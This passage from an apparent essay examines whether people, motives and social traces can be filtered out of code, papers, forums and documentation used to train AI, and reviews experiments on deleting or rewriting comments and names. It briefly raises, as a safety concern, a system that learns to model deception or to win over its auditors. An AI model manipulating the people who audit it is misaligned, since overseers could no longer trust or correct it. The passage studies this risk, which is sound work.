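Now somebody runs the function on 29 February and enters the output as a factual observation. A wrong date reduces the probability that the function works to zero. A right date, which a faulty function might produce half the time, raises it to about 86%. Users ask the factual question of whether the function works, not what a programmer would say about it.

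The 30% in this example is a fact about people: how often programmers claim more than they have checked. To estimate it well, a system has to learn about overconfidence and deadlines. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and their predictor models other agents' planning and deception. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, that a large number of flat-Earth claims would only improve the system's understanding of the people making them. Bengio compares the system in *Introducing LawZero* to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

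Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version could guard against misuse by refusing questions about how agents behave. That limits what users can extract, but the knowledge stays in the model.

Tunney would get much of what she asked for, since each record carries its author's name. Censorship would also be harder, because disputed statements stay in the corpus and a party newspaper's slogan is recorded only as something the newspaper printed. But someone still decides what counts as a fact. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has curated the data adversarially, and they don't analyze such attacks. A government that could have its slogans recorded as facts would have a more effective tool than a keyword list.

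The method is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues state what the labelling must achieve but don't give a complete algorithm for it. They also rule out starting from an existing language model, so a developer has to train the predictor from scratch. Most text outside mathematics and formal science consists of communication acts, so the system might handle factual questions badly in areas where it has seen few facts. Bengio and colleagues expect the shared language and the "X is true" explanations to help the skill transfer to those areas, but present this as an assumption that experiments must test. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with Bengio, reports that critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

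### Where evidence can help

No experiment will show how much credit Tunney deserves or how much risk of censorship is worth accepting, but four of the disagreements depend on facts.

1. How much human content does technical text contain? Kumar and Garrabrant expect at least a little everywhere, even in puzzles. Counting names and complaints gives only a minimum, because it misses implicit traces.
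2. Does technical ability depend on that content? Shah thinks that learning to reason from people is far easier than any alternative, and Garrabrant is less sure. Ablations can test parts of this, such as what happens to coding ability when the comments go.
3. Can filters find it? The safety proposal and the worry about censors both assume that a classifier can recognise human content reliably. If it can't, both are weaker.
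4. Can a model infer the content anyway? If a trained model can reconstruct what the filter removed, a clean corpus offers little protection, however well the filter scored.

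## What code, papers, forums and documentation say about people

Software engineers have partly answered the first of those four questions, how much human content technical text contains. They have spent years classifying what their colleagues write in comments, fault reports and code reviews, mostly to make software easier to maintain. Their counts cover only explicit traces. Below is a rough inventory of the four main kinds of source.

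| Source | People | Organisations | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and its history | Authors, their habits and languages | Copyright owners, other teams, suppliers | Shortcuts, deadlines, work put off |
| Scientific papers | Authors, helpers, people under study | Employers, funders, owners of data | Claims of novelty, conflicts of interest |
| Forums and issue trackers | Who asks, who answers, what they misunderstand | Maintainers, moderators, ranks of contributor | Votes, reputation, pleas for a fix |
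| Documentation | Expected users and their likely mistakes | Access roles, support policies | Reasons to retire a product or play down a failure |

### What programmers write in comments

Pascarella, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2019), in *Classifying code comments in Java software systems*, sorted more than 40,000 lines of comments by hand, according to what each line was for. A third of their 6,000 files came from six open-source projects, such as Apache Hadoop and Google Guava. The rest came from eight commercial systems whose owners were clients of Bruntink's employer. As shares of all comment lines, the categories closest to human content were these:

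| Kind of comment | Open source | Commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Licence text | 39.4% | 3.8% |
| Names of authors and owners | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Notes on work still to do | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| All unfinished or disabled work, including those notes | 3.6% | 14.2% |

Licence text is by far the largest of these categories in open source, and probably the least revealing. A licence header is about eleven lines long, and programmers tend to paste the same one into every file of a project. A reader learns from it who owns the code and what others may do with it, but nothing about how anybody thinks. A developer could delete it without losing any technical content. About 41% of the open-source lines explain what the code does or how to use it safely, and deleting those would be a loss.

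Some explanatory comments give the reason for a design, which Pascarella and colleagues call rationale. An invented example is "Sort twice, because the supplier's file sometimes arrives out of order." This comment records that a supplier is unreliable and stops the next programmer from deleting a line that looks like a mistake. An editor could replace "the supplier's file" with "the input" and keep the explanation, but a filter that deletes whole comments would remove it.

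Rationale is also hard to find automatically. Pascarella and colleagues trained a simple classifier on some projects and tested it on others. When it labelled a line as licence text, it was right at least 98% of the time in each of the six open-source projects. For rationale, its precision ranged from zero to 67%. A modern language model would presumably do much better, but this order of difficulty is a problem for anyone planning a filter, because the human content that is easiest to find, such as licence text, matters least.

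The open-source projects had 38 lines of comments for every 100 lines of code, while the commercial ones had fewer than one. Training corpora draw mainly on public repositories, so models are trained mainly on the kind of code in which programmers explain themselves most. Eight clients of one firm are a small sample, though, and all the code was in Java. *What do class comments tell us?* (2020), a study of Smalltalk, reports that commenting practice varies greatly between systems and languages. For example, notes about pending work were less frequent in Smalltalk than in Java, C and C++.

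In *Preprocessing Source Code Comments for Linguistic Models*, Matskevich and Gordon (2022) examined which Python comments are human language. They collected 2.47 million comments from 840 of the most popular projects on GitHub, and nearly half were duplicates. About 13% contained code or mathematics, 3% were in languages other than English, and just under 3% were copyright notices. Removing the duplicates reduced the copyright notices from 66,118 to 7,627. Raw line counts like those for Java therefore overstate how much information legal text contains.

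Their categories don't match the distinction between human and technical content, because Matskevich and Gordon wanted material for a program that completes English comments. They set aside comments in French or Chinese, which suggest where a programmer comes from, along with blocks of disabled code, which can show what somebody tried and gave up on. They found copyright notices reliably by searching for the word "copyright". No such rule worked for licence clauses, since the word "license" also appears in ordinary comments about programs that manage licences. (The Java classifier had more to go on, including a line's position in the file.)

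Removing every comment from code would still leave some prose behind. Petty and colleagues point out that code also contains natural language in string literals, the quoted text that a program stores or displays. For example, an expenses program might show the message "Ask your line manager to approve this claim." Deleting that message would change what the program does.

### Names, addresses and passwords

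To find and mask personal data in its code, the BigCode project had 1,399 crowd-workers in 35 countries annotate 12,000 extracts, each about fifty lines long, in 31 programming languages (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023, *StarCoder*). The workers marked 22,950 items of personal data and, for names and contact details, also recorded the context.

| Type | In a licence header | As an example or placeholder | Elsewhere |
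|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses | 3,141 | 1,407 | 5,470 |
| Names | 3,105 | 318 | 2,477 |
| Usernames | 503 | 328 | 780 |

The workers also marked 2,526 IP addresses, 1,702 secret IDs, 598 passwords and 308 keys, and labelled 287 items as ambiguous.

These figures don't show how often personal data occurs in ordinary code. The project had picked 7,100 of the extracts because automatic tools detected things like keys, e-mail addresses and IP addresses in them. The split by context is more informative. More than half of the names were in licence headers, where authors usually put them on purpose to get credit. (The selection may have inflated that share too, since a header with a name in it often has an e-mail address as well.)

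Li and colleagues recognised that names in headers might not need masking, but their detector was poor at telling headers from other contexts, so they trained it to treat all names alike. In tests it found 97% of names, and 86% of the items it flagged as names were correct. The project then replaced names, e-mail addresses, keys and passwords with placeholders, as Hugging Face later did in The Stack v3. The placeholders replaced credits of the kind Justine Tunney wants kept as well as names leaked by accident.

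Some personal data stayed in the dataset. The detector kept confusing usernames with parts of file paths and other syntax, so the project did not remove usernames from the code. To avoid false alarms, it also ignored any detected name without a space. A comment such as "check with Priya before changing this" would therefore have kept Priya's name, along with the information that one person on the team understands that part of the program. The project gave up on secret IDs because even the human annotators had found only about half of them.

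Removing names and passwords almost never loses technical content. IP addresses need more care, because some are constants that network programs rely on. Li and colleagues kept private addresses and those of well-known public servers, and replaced the rest with invented addresses of the same type.

The developers also added some social information. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, and the developers sorted star counts into five bands, from none to over 1,000. They placed the band before roughly a fifth of the code files, and independently did the same with the repository's name and the file's name. Stars are a crude record of what programmers approve of, so this label gave the model the sort of knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument is about withholding.

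### Confessed shortcuts

Programmers' admissions are better evidence of how they behave under pressure than a list of names. Technical debt is programmers' term for a shortcut that saves time now but creates work later, and researchers call it self-admitted when someone writes down that they took one.

*Automatic Identification of Self-Admitted Technical Debt from Four Different Sources* (2022) covers 103 open-source Apache projects. Its sources are code comments, commit messages (notes programmers attach to each saved change), pull requests (proposed changes that others review) and issues (bug reports and feature requests).

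| Where | Items examined | Share admitting debt |
|---|---|---|
| Code comments | 9.7 million | 5.2% |
| Commit messages | 0.9 million | 11.3% |
| Entries in issues | 3.5 million | 13.0% |
| Entries in pull requests | 2.9 million | 15.0% |

These estimates come from a classifier that was only moderately accurate, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1) of 0.61. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but the gap between comments and the conversation around the code is large. Length may explain some of the gap, because reviewers' remarks tend to be longer than comments and have more room for an admission.

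Many of the admissions are also fairly mundane. The words that best identify them in code comments include "hack", "todo" and "workaround", while the top word in commit messages and issues is "typo". A spelling mistake in a manual counts as technical debt but reveals nothing about anyone's incentives, so the share of text that exposes a motive must be well below these figures.

Programmers can explain why they take shortcuts when someone asks them. In *Stakeholder Criteria in Technical Debt Decision-Making* (2026), one developer says, "We have to deliver quickly, so we end up doing what we can." Another says that the team repays its debt when there is a break. The criteria practitioners mentioned include deadlines, cost, workload, client satisfaction and market pressure. Their answers are evidence of why people take shortcuts, but they don't show how often people write the reason down. They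 also help explain what a model could learn from a comment that reads only "hack, fix later". The deadline is only implied, but a reader who has seen many such comments next to rushed code can guess at it.

Some admissions concern other people's work. In *Wait For It*, Maipradit, Treude and colleagues (2019) read 335 comments that admit debt and identified a class they call "on-hold", in which the programmer is waiting for an event or for a feature that somebody else has to build. An invented example is "remove this once the database team releases version 4." It shows that one team depends on another and can't hurry it. A filter could safely cut "the database team" but has to keep "version 4", or nobody will know when to remove the workaround.

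Programmers also consider who will read their admissions of technical debt. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry* (2022) draws on interviews with twelve practitioners. Five said that a comment warns whoever reads the code next, and six valued issues because the whole team can see them. *Beyond the Code* (2020) examined 167 issues about technical debt, and a detection tool found a matching admission in the code for only 48 of them, or 28.7%. The true overlap is probably higher, since all the matches came from two repositories and the others had no linked code changes to check. Still, removing comments from a corpus but keeping issues would leave many admissions in place.

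According to *Identification and Remediation of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Issue Trackers* (2020), developers eventually fix or remove about 72% of the technical debt admitted in issues, and an earlier study put the figure for code comments at 77%. The person who created the debt is often the one who removes it. A snapshot of today's code therefore misses most past admissions, but the history of changes keeps them. Li and colleagues trained StarCoder on 7.7 million commits, each with the code before the change, the commit message and the code after it. A single training document can therefore contain the shortcut, the embarrassed comment and the repair.

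When a programmer admits to a shortcut, a filter can usually remove the reason for it safely, but often not the mention of the shortcut itself, because phrases such as "not thread-safe" and "not supported" (both typical of the Apache admissions) are warnings. Without them, the code looks more reliable than it is, as the invoice function did once its comment was removed.

### Issue trackers and question sites

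StarCoder's training text included about 31 million GitHub issue and pull-request conversations, about 7% of the total by volume. Each raw entry included its author's username, the message, the action taken and the date. The project's filtering favoured human exchange. It removed comments by bots and issues with very little text, and it treated the number of participants as a sign of quality. It kept conversations between two or more people, and kept those with a single participant only if they were fairly short.

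Li and colleagues then replaced each participant's username with a number that stayed the same throughout the conversation. This protects privacy reasonably well, although the usernames of people who were only mentioned stayed in the text. It hides almost nothing about how people deal with each other. A model can still follow participant 2 as they object, get an answer from participant 1 and give way, and it can follow millions of exchanges like this.

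It is hard to delete the social part of such a conversation without losing technical information. One reviewer of Apache ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of computers, wrote "sorry I still not see value in denial-of-service tests". The apology could be deleted, but the objection is a technical judgement about which tests are worth having, and a reader who sees only the proposed change and its approval won't know that anyone doubted the tests. Tone can also convey technical information. A filter could remove plain insults without loss, but "do not merge this, it will destroy people's files" is angry because the fault is serious, and a polite paraphrase may make the fault sound minor.

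Issue discussions also contain the reasons that programmers leave out of their code. For *Issue Retrieval and Verification Enhanced Supplementary Code Comment Generation* (2025), three developers classified comments that add background to code, and 94% fell into five types. These included rationale and directives, which tell other programmers what they may and may not do. The paper's method searches issue reports for this kind of information and uses it to write new comments. This only works if the reports contain the reasons, so a developer who excluded issue trackers from training data for their social content would also lose much of the explanation for why programs are written as they are.

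The StackExchange sites, such as Stack Overflow, have more formal roles. One person asks a question, others answer, and the asker can accept one answer. Readers vote, and the votes add up to a public reputation that gives users extra rights, including some power to edit and close other people's questions. The sites therefore record what beginners misunderstand, who has authority and what people do to gain reputation.

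Usernames and reputation scores are easy to cut from a forum thread, but the asker's misunderstanding is hard to remove because it is usually the subject. Suppose somebody asks why their dates sort in the wrong order, having assumed the computer would know that "10 March" comes after "9 March". The answer makes sense only to a reader who knows about that assumption. A corpus of such questions contains many wrong beliefs about computers, along with corrections, which makes it very good material for learning how programmers go wrong.

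Removing the influence of votes is also difficult. If one answer has 200 votes and another has 3, a model trained without the counts has to infer which answer is more reliable. A developer might avoid this by keeping only the popular answer and deleting its count, but the corpus would still reflect what many programmers found convincing, which isn't always what was correct.

### Papers and the files behind them

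Scientific papers have the most orderly human content of the four sources, because much of it appears in fixed places. For example, the first page of Li and colleagues' paper on StarCoder lists the authors with 38 affiliations, from Hugging Face and IBM to "Independent". A developer could remove such lists, and the acknowledgements and funding statements found in many papers, without losing any results.

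In the body of their paper, Li and colleagues report that they removed near-duplicate files from the code but, for lack of time, not from the commits. They also left the programming language Swift out of the training data "due to human error". These statements are a scientific paper's equivalent of self-admitted technical debt. An editor could cut the reasons but would still have to report the missing steps, because they affect what the model learned. Without the reasons, a reader might suppose that the researchers had a technical objection to Swift.

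Affiliations sometimes matter to the result too. Pascarella and colleagues could study commercial code because Bruntink's employer had clients who allowed it, but confidentiality agreements stop them from publishing that part of their data. These business arrangements are why the sample has eight unnamed systems and why other researchers can't check the classification.

Citations also combine credit with content. Petty and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison of models trained with and without code, partly because the models trained with code had about 42 billion tokens of training text and the others had about 26.5 billion. A filter could remove the names of the scientists they criticise, but if it also removed the criticism, the earlier result would look stronger than it is.

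Persuasive framing is easier to give up. Li and colleagues call their tests "the most comprehensive evaluation of Code LLMs to date", and readers don't need that phrase to learn how the model scored. But a model trained on many papers will see such phrases next to results of every quality, and it can learn how scientists present weak evidence to reviewers. Anyone worried that a system might win over its auditors should probably care more about this framing than about the list of authors.

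In some papers, people are the subject. Li and colleagues are describing their method when they report that annotators received $7.30 an hour, a rate set with minimum wages and purchasing power in mind. Every study that measures how well two human judges agree is also describing people as part of its method. A paper on how drivers react to a warning light would have no technical content without the drivers.

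Papers also have a hidden layer. Many scientists write in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which a percent sign keeps the rest of the line off the printed page. arXiv lets readers download the source files of many papers, so these invisible lines are public. They can include notes between co-authors, paragraphs from old drafts and remarks about referees. Tools for cleaning the files before submission are easy to find, and arXiv itself recommends some, but plenty of hidden material gets through all the same. An invented but plausible line would be:

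```latex
% Referee 2 will hate this. Move the failed run to the appendix?
```

A comment like this shows that the writer is picturing a particular critic and has an incentive to make a failure less visible. Deleting such comments does less damage than any other removal of human content from the four sources, since the printed paper doesn't need them. But if the co-authors left the failed run out of the paper, the comment is the only remaining evidence that it happened.

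The hidden lines don't appear on the printed page, so a model trains on them only if developers extract the text from the source files and leave the lines in. StarCoder's training text included 522,778 files of TeX, the system LaTeX is built on, which came from GitHub repositories, not from arXiv. The project's cleaning targeted data files, duplicates and personal details, so a remark about Referee 2 would most likely have stayed.

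### Documentation

Much of the documentation on GitHub is in Markdown, a simple format for text with headings and links. Markdown files made up nearly 10% of the text used to train the code model StarCoder, second only to Java. Together, Markdown files and conversations in GitHub issues made up about a sixth of the training text, and this portion was mainly prose that people had written for other people.

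Documentation mostly reveals how its writers imagine the reader, since it has fewer personal admissions than an issue tracker and fewer names than a paper. An instruction such as "wait for the green light before you unplug the drive" implies an impatient reader, and a manual that explains what a folder is implies a reader new to computers. Writers form these expectations from experience with real users and rely on them to decide which steps to spell out. A filter can hardly delete the expectations, because they aren't in any one sentence.

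**Deprecation notices** are warnings to users that a feature is being phased out. They are rare in code, where Pascarella and colleagues put them at 0.2% of open-source comment lines, and longer ones appear in release notes and manuals. Suppose one reads: "Version 2 stops working on 30 June. Customers with a support contract can use it until December. We can no longer afford to maintain two versions." A programmer needs the first sentence but not the third, which is about money. The second describes a commercial favour to paying customers, but it is also a specification if the software checks contracts before it shuts off.

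Python's design documents, which are in the Common Pile, record decisions of this kind more fully. Along with the accepted proposals, the documents include arguments about why Python lacks certain features that people keep asking for. These arguments are based largely on what programmers would find confusing.

**Access rules** are harder to separate. A hospital's manual might state that nurses may read prescriptions but only doctors may change them. A developer could rename the roles A and B, as with the names in the invoice function, but would still have to implement a rule that gives one group a power the other lacks.

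**User-interface guidance** depends even more on facts about people. Typical advice is to ask for confirmation before deleting a file, to keep the "delete" button away from the "save" button, and not to rely on colour alone, because some people can't tell red from green. All of this advice is based on human attention, habits or eyesight, so a filter that removed facts about people would leave little more than a list of interface controls.

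**Incident reports** explain why a system failed. Many engineering teams deliberately leave names out of them, so that colleagues will describe their mistakes honestly. These teams have already removed the most obvious explicit trace, for reasons of their own, and what is left is still full of psychology. An invented report might read:

> At 02:10 the engineer on call silenced the disk alarm, which had gone off falsely on each of the previous eleven nights. At 02:55 the disk filled and payments stopped.

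A filter could remove "the engineer on call" from the outage report with little loss. Removing the eleven false alarms would hide the cause of the outage, because people stop listening to an alarm that is usually wrong. Readers would learn only that a disk filled up, and the obvious lesson would be to buy a bigger one.

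## What happens to coding ability when comments and names are changed

Deleting comments to remove their human and social content also removes technical explanations, and researchers can test whether that loss harms a model's coding ability. Since 2020, several groups have trained models on code after deleting, adding or rewriting its comments and names. These groups wanted to build better programming tools and did not consider manipulation or audits, so their results are only indirect evidence about the safety proposal.

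### Deleting comments

*Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) describes TransCoder, a Facebook model that translates functions between C++, Java and Python. It learned from public GitHub code, without matched pairs of programs, by filling in hidden tokens, repairing damaged functions, and translating functions into another language and back. The researchers trained it once on code with comments and once on code without them. They counted a translation as correct only if it gave the same output as a known correct function on all ten test inputs.

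The table gives the percentage of functions that each version translated correctly, first with a single translation and then with 25 candidates, at least one of which had to be correct.

| Direction | One candidate, comments deleted | One candidate, comments kept | 25 candidates, comments deleted | 25 candidates, comments kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Java | 62.2 | 60.9 | 75.3 | 74.8 |
| C++ to Python | 40.8 | 44.5 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
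| Java to C++ | 76.8 | 80.9 | 89.1 | 91.6 |
| Java to Python | 46.4 | 35.0 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| Python to C++ | 34.1 | 32.2 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Python to Java | 33.9 | 24.7 | 56.3 | 56.1 |

Lachaux and colleagues concluded that keeping comments helps in three of the six translation directions (C++ to Python, Java to C++ and Java to Python) and makes no significant difference in the others. That fairly summarizes the results with many candidate translations, but with a single candidate, deleting comments gave the better score in four directions, by 9 points or more in two of them. Averaged over all six directions, the version without comments scored 49.0 with one candidate, compared with 46.4 for the version with comments. With 25 candidates, it scored 68.1, compared with 69.3. Each direction has fewer than 500 test functions, so a difference of a point or two could easily be chance. The experiment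 doesn't show that deleting comments consistently hurts performance.

The proposed explanation for the benefit is that comments use the same English words in every programming language, which helps the model match one language to another. If so, a remark about Friday's deadline might help as much as a description of a loop, because only the shared vocabulary would matter. But this benefit is specific to translation between programming languages, and the English in names and displayed messages provides some of it even without comments.

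TransCoder was trained on code with the comments left in. Later researchers worked mostly on models that write code from a description, and some began to ask whether public code has too few comments.

In *Code Needs Comments*, Song, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested both removing and adding comments. They further trained Llama 2, a general language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 40 billion tokens of Python. One version of the Python files had no comments, one had the programmers' own comments, and one had extra comments written by a language model. The main test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems in which the model has to complete a function from its heading and description. MBPP is a similar set of basic Python exercises.

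| Training files | Comments as share of characters | HumanEval, one attempt | HumanEval, ten attempts | MBPP, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 12.3% | 23.7% | 20.8% |
| Comments deleted | 0% | 16.5% | 34.2% | 19.0% |
| Original comments | 21.9% | 17.1% | 39.1% | 20.4% |
| Comments added | 32.6% | 23.2% | 38.8% | 29.2% |

With one attempt per problem, the model trained on code with every comment deleted solved 27 HumanEval problems, compared with 28 for the model trained on the original code. With ten attempts, its score was nearly five percentage points lower. The comparison also favored the model trained without comments, because it saw the code more times. Deleting comments reduced the files from 20.8 billion tokens to 16.7 billion, so training on 40 billion tokens covered the code about 2.4 times instead of 1.9. A developer who deleted comments and didn't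 use the freed space for more training on code might see a larger loss.

### Deleting or changing names

Llama 2 had already been trained on a lot of English, so it didn't need comments to learn the language in which people write programming problems. In *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical Inference Performance?* (2024), Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues trained a model from scratch on about 200 million tokens of Python, using the design of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters).

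They prepared four copies of the Python code. The first was unchanged. The second had no comments and no docstrings, which are the quoted descriptions that programmers put at the top of a function. The third and fourth also had no comments, and their names were changed: the third had scrambled names, and the fourth had a random eight-character string in place of each name. All four copies were still grammatically correct.

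The test was a set of logic puzzles in English, called Formal Logic Deduction, rather than programming tasks. Each puzzle gives some facts and a hypothesis, and the model must answer whether the hypothesis is proved, disproved or unknown. Each prompt included three worked examples. A second test, bAbi, has simpler questions with one-word answers.

| Training files | Logic puzzles | Harder logic puzzles | bAbi |
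|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 34% | 34% | 5% |
| Comments deleted | 23% | 21% | 4% |
| Comments deleted, names scrambled | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Comments deleted, names random | 0% | 0% | 1% |

A model that guessed at random among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time, so the models that scored zero must have given few, if any, of the permitted answers. The best score, 34%, is no better than guessing, as Uchiyama and colleagues acknowledge. The table therefore mainly measures whether a model can recognise the form of the answer from the examples and produce it.

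Uchiyama and colleagues had expected that deleting comments alone would prevent this, since it removes most of the ordinary English. The model still managed it fairly often, probably because the names in code are made of English words. In their sample file, the version without comments still has names such as `calc_hash`, `resize` and `filename`.

**Random names** remove most of the remaining English, leaving only Python's keywords and the occasional quoted string. The renaming is consistent, so the program's structure survives, as in the second step of the invoice example. But a model that has seen almost no English understands little of a question in English. Random names are also hard to predict and take up several tokens each, so 200 million tokens probably held fewer programs.

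**Scrambled names** do a different kind of damage. The English words stay, but each occurrence of a name becomes some other name drawn at random from the same file, so a variable is called one thing on one line and something else on the next. Treated in this way, the invoice function might look like this:

```python
def total(manager, invoice, approve):
    if employee.manager < 5000:
        return approve.total(employee)
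    if invoice == invoice:
        return False
    return total.employee(manager) and approve.invoice(total)
```

After scrambling, the office vocabulary is still there, but nobody could work out the approval rule. A model predicts normal code better if it tracks which name goes with which value, but this tracking doesn't help with scrambled code. Following three worked examples probably requires the same kind of tracking, because the model has to identify what appeared in a certain position earlier and put the same sort of thing there again. Uchiyama and colleagues conclude that models learn from the dependencies in code as well as from its grammar.

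Deleting comments did the least damage because it preserved the English names and the dependencies. A developer who wanted to hide words like `employee` and `manager` would presumably choose consistent random names, which preserve the dependencies. But a model trained only on such code would have no language in which people could give it instructions, and adding prose to teach it one would reintroduce content about people. Le and colleagues' test on the Minesweeper program, described earlier, couldn't reveal this problem because GPT-4o had already learned English and ordinary names before it was shown code without them.

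This experiment is weak evidence about programming, because nobody tested whether the models could write code. A model trained on random names might write good programs full of random names. The models were also tiny by current standards, and each score comes from a single training run.

### Adding comments

The largest effect in Song and colleagues' experiment came from adding comments. They had GPT-4 comment on more than 4,000 files, checked the results by hand, and used them to train Code Llama, Meta's programming version of Llama, to write comments. An unconstrained model tends to alter or drop some of the code while commenting on it, so their software copied each original line of code into the output and had the model write only the comments. This kept the programmers' original names unchanged.

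Llama 2 solved 38 HumanEval problems on the first attempt after training on the files with extra comments, compared with 28 after training on the originals. With ten attempts per problem, the advantage disappeared. The extra comments seem to have made the model's first answer more reliable without expanding the range of problems it could solve at all.

Code Llama was much better at coding than Llama 2, so its comments might have transferred some of that ability to Llama 2. Song and colleagues therefore also trained Code Llama on its own comments. It solved 39.0% of HumanEval problems, compared with 33.5% after training on the same files without the added comments, but its MBPP score was lower (43.0% against 44.8%). They also trained two versions of Code Llama to follow instructions, one previously trained on the files with added comments and the other on the full original set of Python files.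 The two scored about the same on HumanEval (65.9% against 66.5%), and the version with added comments scored higher on MBPP (58.6% against 55.8%). A second round of self-written comments brought only marginal gains. GPT-4 wrote the examples used to train Code Llama to write comments, so the comments may still have introduced some outside knowledge.

The added comments describe what code does. Examples from a sample printed by Song and colleagues include "import necessary libraries" and "get the class name from the command line arguments". Neither mentions a person, a deadline or an employer. So a developer might delete all the programmers' comments and have a model write explanations in their place, although Song and colleagues didn't try that combination.

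### Comments at the time of use

Vitale, Scalabrino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, completely replaced the programmers' comments. Researchers working on automatic bug fixing have routinely deleted comments from their training data, a practice that goes back to older networks with small vocabularies. Vitale and colleagues wanted to know whether deleting comments makes modern models perform worse.

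One study collected pairs of Java methods, one with a bug and one with the fix, and deleted every comment. GPT-3.5 then wrote five one-sentence comments for each method, on what it does, why it exists, how it works, how to use it and what should always be true of it. The researchers trained two small models to fix bugs, using about 93,000 pairs with and without the new comments. They tested each model on about 11,600 other methods, also with and without comments. A fix counted as correct only if it exactly matched the programmer's.

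| Model | Comments in training | Exact fixes, test without comments | Exact fixes, test with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ (220 million parameters) | No | 3.26% | 3.73% |
| CodeT5+ | Yes | 2.78% | 9.80% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion parameters) | No | 5.57% | 7.90% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Yes | 5.09% | 12.77% |

CodeT5+ made more than three times as many exact fixes when comments were present in both training and testing as when they were present only in training. A model trained with comments but tested without them did slightly worse than one trained and tested without them. This suggests that training with comments taught the models to use comments when fixing code, but didn't make them better at fixing uncommented code.

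The size of the gain depends on GPT-3.5 having written the comments from the fixed method rather than the faulty one. In one case, the faulty method failed to store a data buffer, and the comment described the method as ensuring that such a buffer is available, which nearly reveals the fix. When Vitale and colleagues tested the models with comments written from the faulty method, the gain vanished. CodeT5+'s score fell from 3.26% to 2.92% when trained without comments and from 2.78% to 2.67% when trained with them. Vitale and colleagues present the experiment as a test of whether good documentation can help, not as a usable repair tool.

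Real comments can help for the same reason. In one method from their data, the developer's comment says the method notifies nearby devices of a change, but the code never sends the notification. Without the comment, nothing would show that anything was missing. Vitale and colleagues also tried leaving out the sentences on how a method works, since developers rarely write those. CodeT5+ still made 91% more exact fixes than the version with no comments in training or testing.

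Larger models also respond to comments. In a small additional test, OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 went from 6.11% to 8.63% on the same methods without any special training. In *Inside Out*, Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed (2025) looked for the mechanism in three versions of Qwen, an openly available model with about 32 billion parameters. They took Java files from popular projects, made a copy of each without comments, and recorded the model's internal state at each of its 64 layers after it processed each file. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the states for commented files from those for uncommented ones. With as few as 15 pairs of files, the median accuracy across layers was above 90% for all three versions.

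The classifier computes the probability that a file has comments from the internal state *e*:

P(comments | e) = sigmoid(w · e + b)

Here *w* and *b* are the numbers the classifier has learned, and the sigmoid function maps any value to the range from 0 to 1. Moving a state in the direction of *w* makes it look more like one produced by commented code. Imani and colleagues could therefore shift a state *e* to e′ = e + εv, where *v* is that direction and ε is the smallest amount that brings the probability to 99%. The model then treats a bare file as though it had comments. Shifting the state the other way, until the probability falls to 1%, makes the model treat a commented file as bare.

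These pushes changed performance on translating, completing and revising code by between −90% and +67%, depending on the model and the task. The percentages are relative, so a fall from 10 correct answers to 1 would count as −90%. The translation test had only 43 programs. Imani and colleagues didn't compare their pushes with equally large ones in random directions, so part of the damage may come from disturbing the network in any direction. The classifiers do show that these models encode whether comments are present.

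But they sorted comments by form, into short notes beside the code, longer runs of notes, and the formal description blocks at the top of Java methods, which the models registered most clearly. The classifier would treat a formal block explaining a formula the same as one in which a programmer blamed another department.

More comments in a prompt aren't always better, either. Imani and colleagues mention earlier tests in which removing comments did not significantly change how well models understood code, and others in which removing them improved results for most models. In another test, wrong comments did substantial harm while missing ones did little.

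### Rewriting instead of deleting

Rewriting every file with a language model is the newest of these approaches and has produced the largest gains. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) started with 41 million Python files from The Stack v2. They discarded files that failed Python's syntax check, then those that scored below 7 out of 10 on a standard style checker, which left 24.1 million.

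Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, then rewrote the remaining files in two passes. In the first pass, it followed Google's Python style guide, gave variables, functions and classes clearer names, added comments and docstrings, and split long functions into shorter ones. In the second pass, it made each file self-contained, replaced slow algorithms with faster ones, and turned trivial snippets into useful examples.

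To measure each step, Fujii and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 50 billion tokens, 8 billion of them from the code under test. They kept the rest of the mixture the same.

| Step | Gain in points on HumanEval and a stricter version of it |
|---|---|
| Both filters together | about 1 to 2 |
| First pass: names, comments and style | 7 to 9 |
| Second pass: completeness and algorithms | 5 to 6 |

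A model trained on the rewritten code scored 17 points higher on HumanEval than one trained on Stack-Edu, a set of Python code that other researchers had filtered for educational quality. In a similar comparison with a different starting model, Qwen2, the lead was about 10 points.

The first pass changed names, comments and several other things together, so nobody can tell how much of the 7 to 9 points came from comments or names alone. Llama 3.3 is also far more capable than the model being trained, and training on its rewritten files may transfer some of its skill. Fujii and colleagues chose to train a fairly weak model because models near the best available gain little from extra data of this kind. Their 17-point gain therefore doesn't predict what a leading developer would gain.

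After the first pass introduced new names, scores on MBPP fell by about 10 points, apparently because the trained model had learned to give functions conventional names, while the tests called them by unconventional ones. The programs crashed with "undefined" errors before the tests could check whether they worked. Fujii and colleagues dropped MBPP from their evaluation for this reason. Anyone who changes the names in a corpus could run into the same problem, and might mistake mismatched names for a loss of coding ability.

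The style score included a penalty that grew with the proportion of comments, so an otherwise faultless file could fail if it consisted largely of comments. The penalty was meant to catch files that contain text and hardly any working code. Llama 3.3 then added new comments and docstrings to the files that passed. None of the eight changes that Fujii and colleagues list is about removing people from the data.

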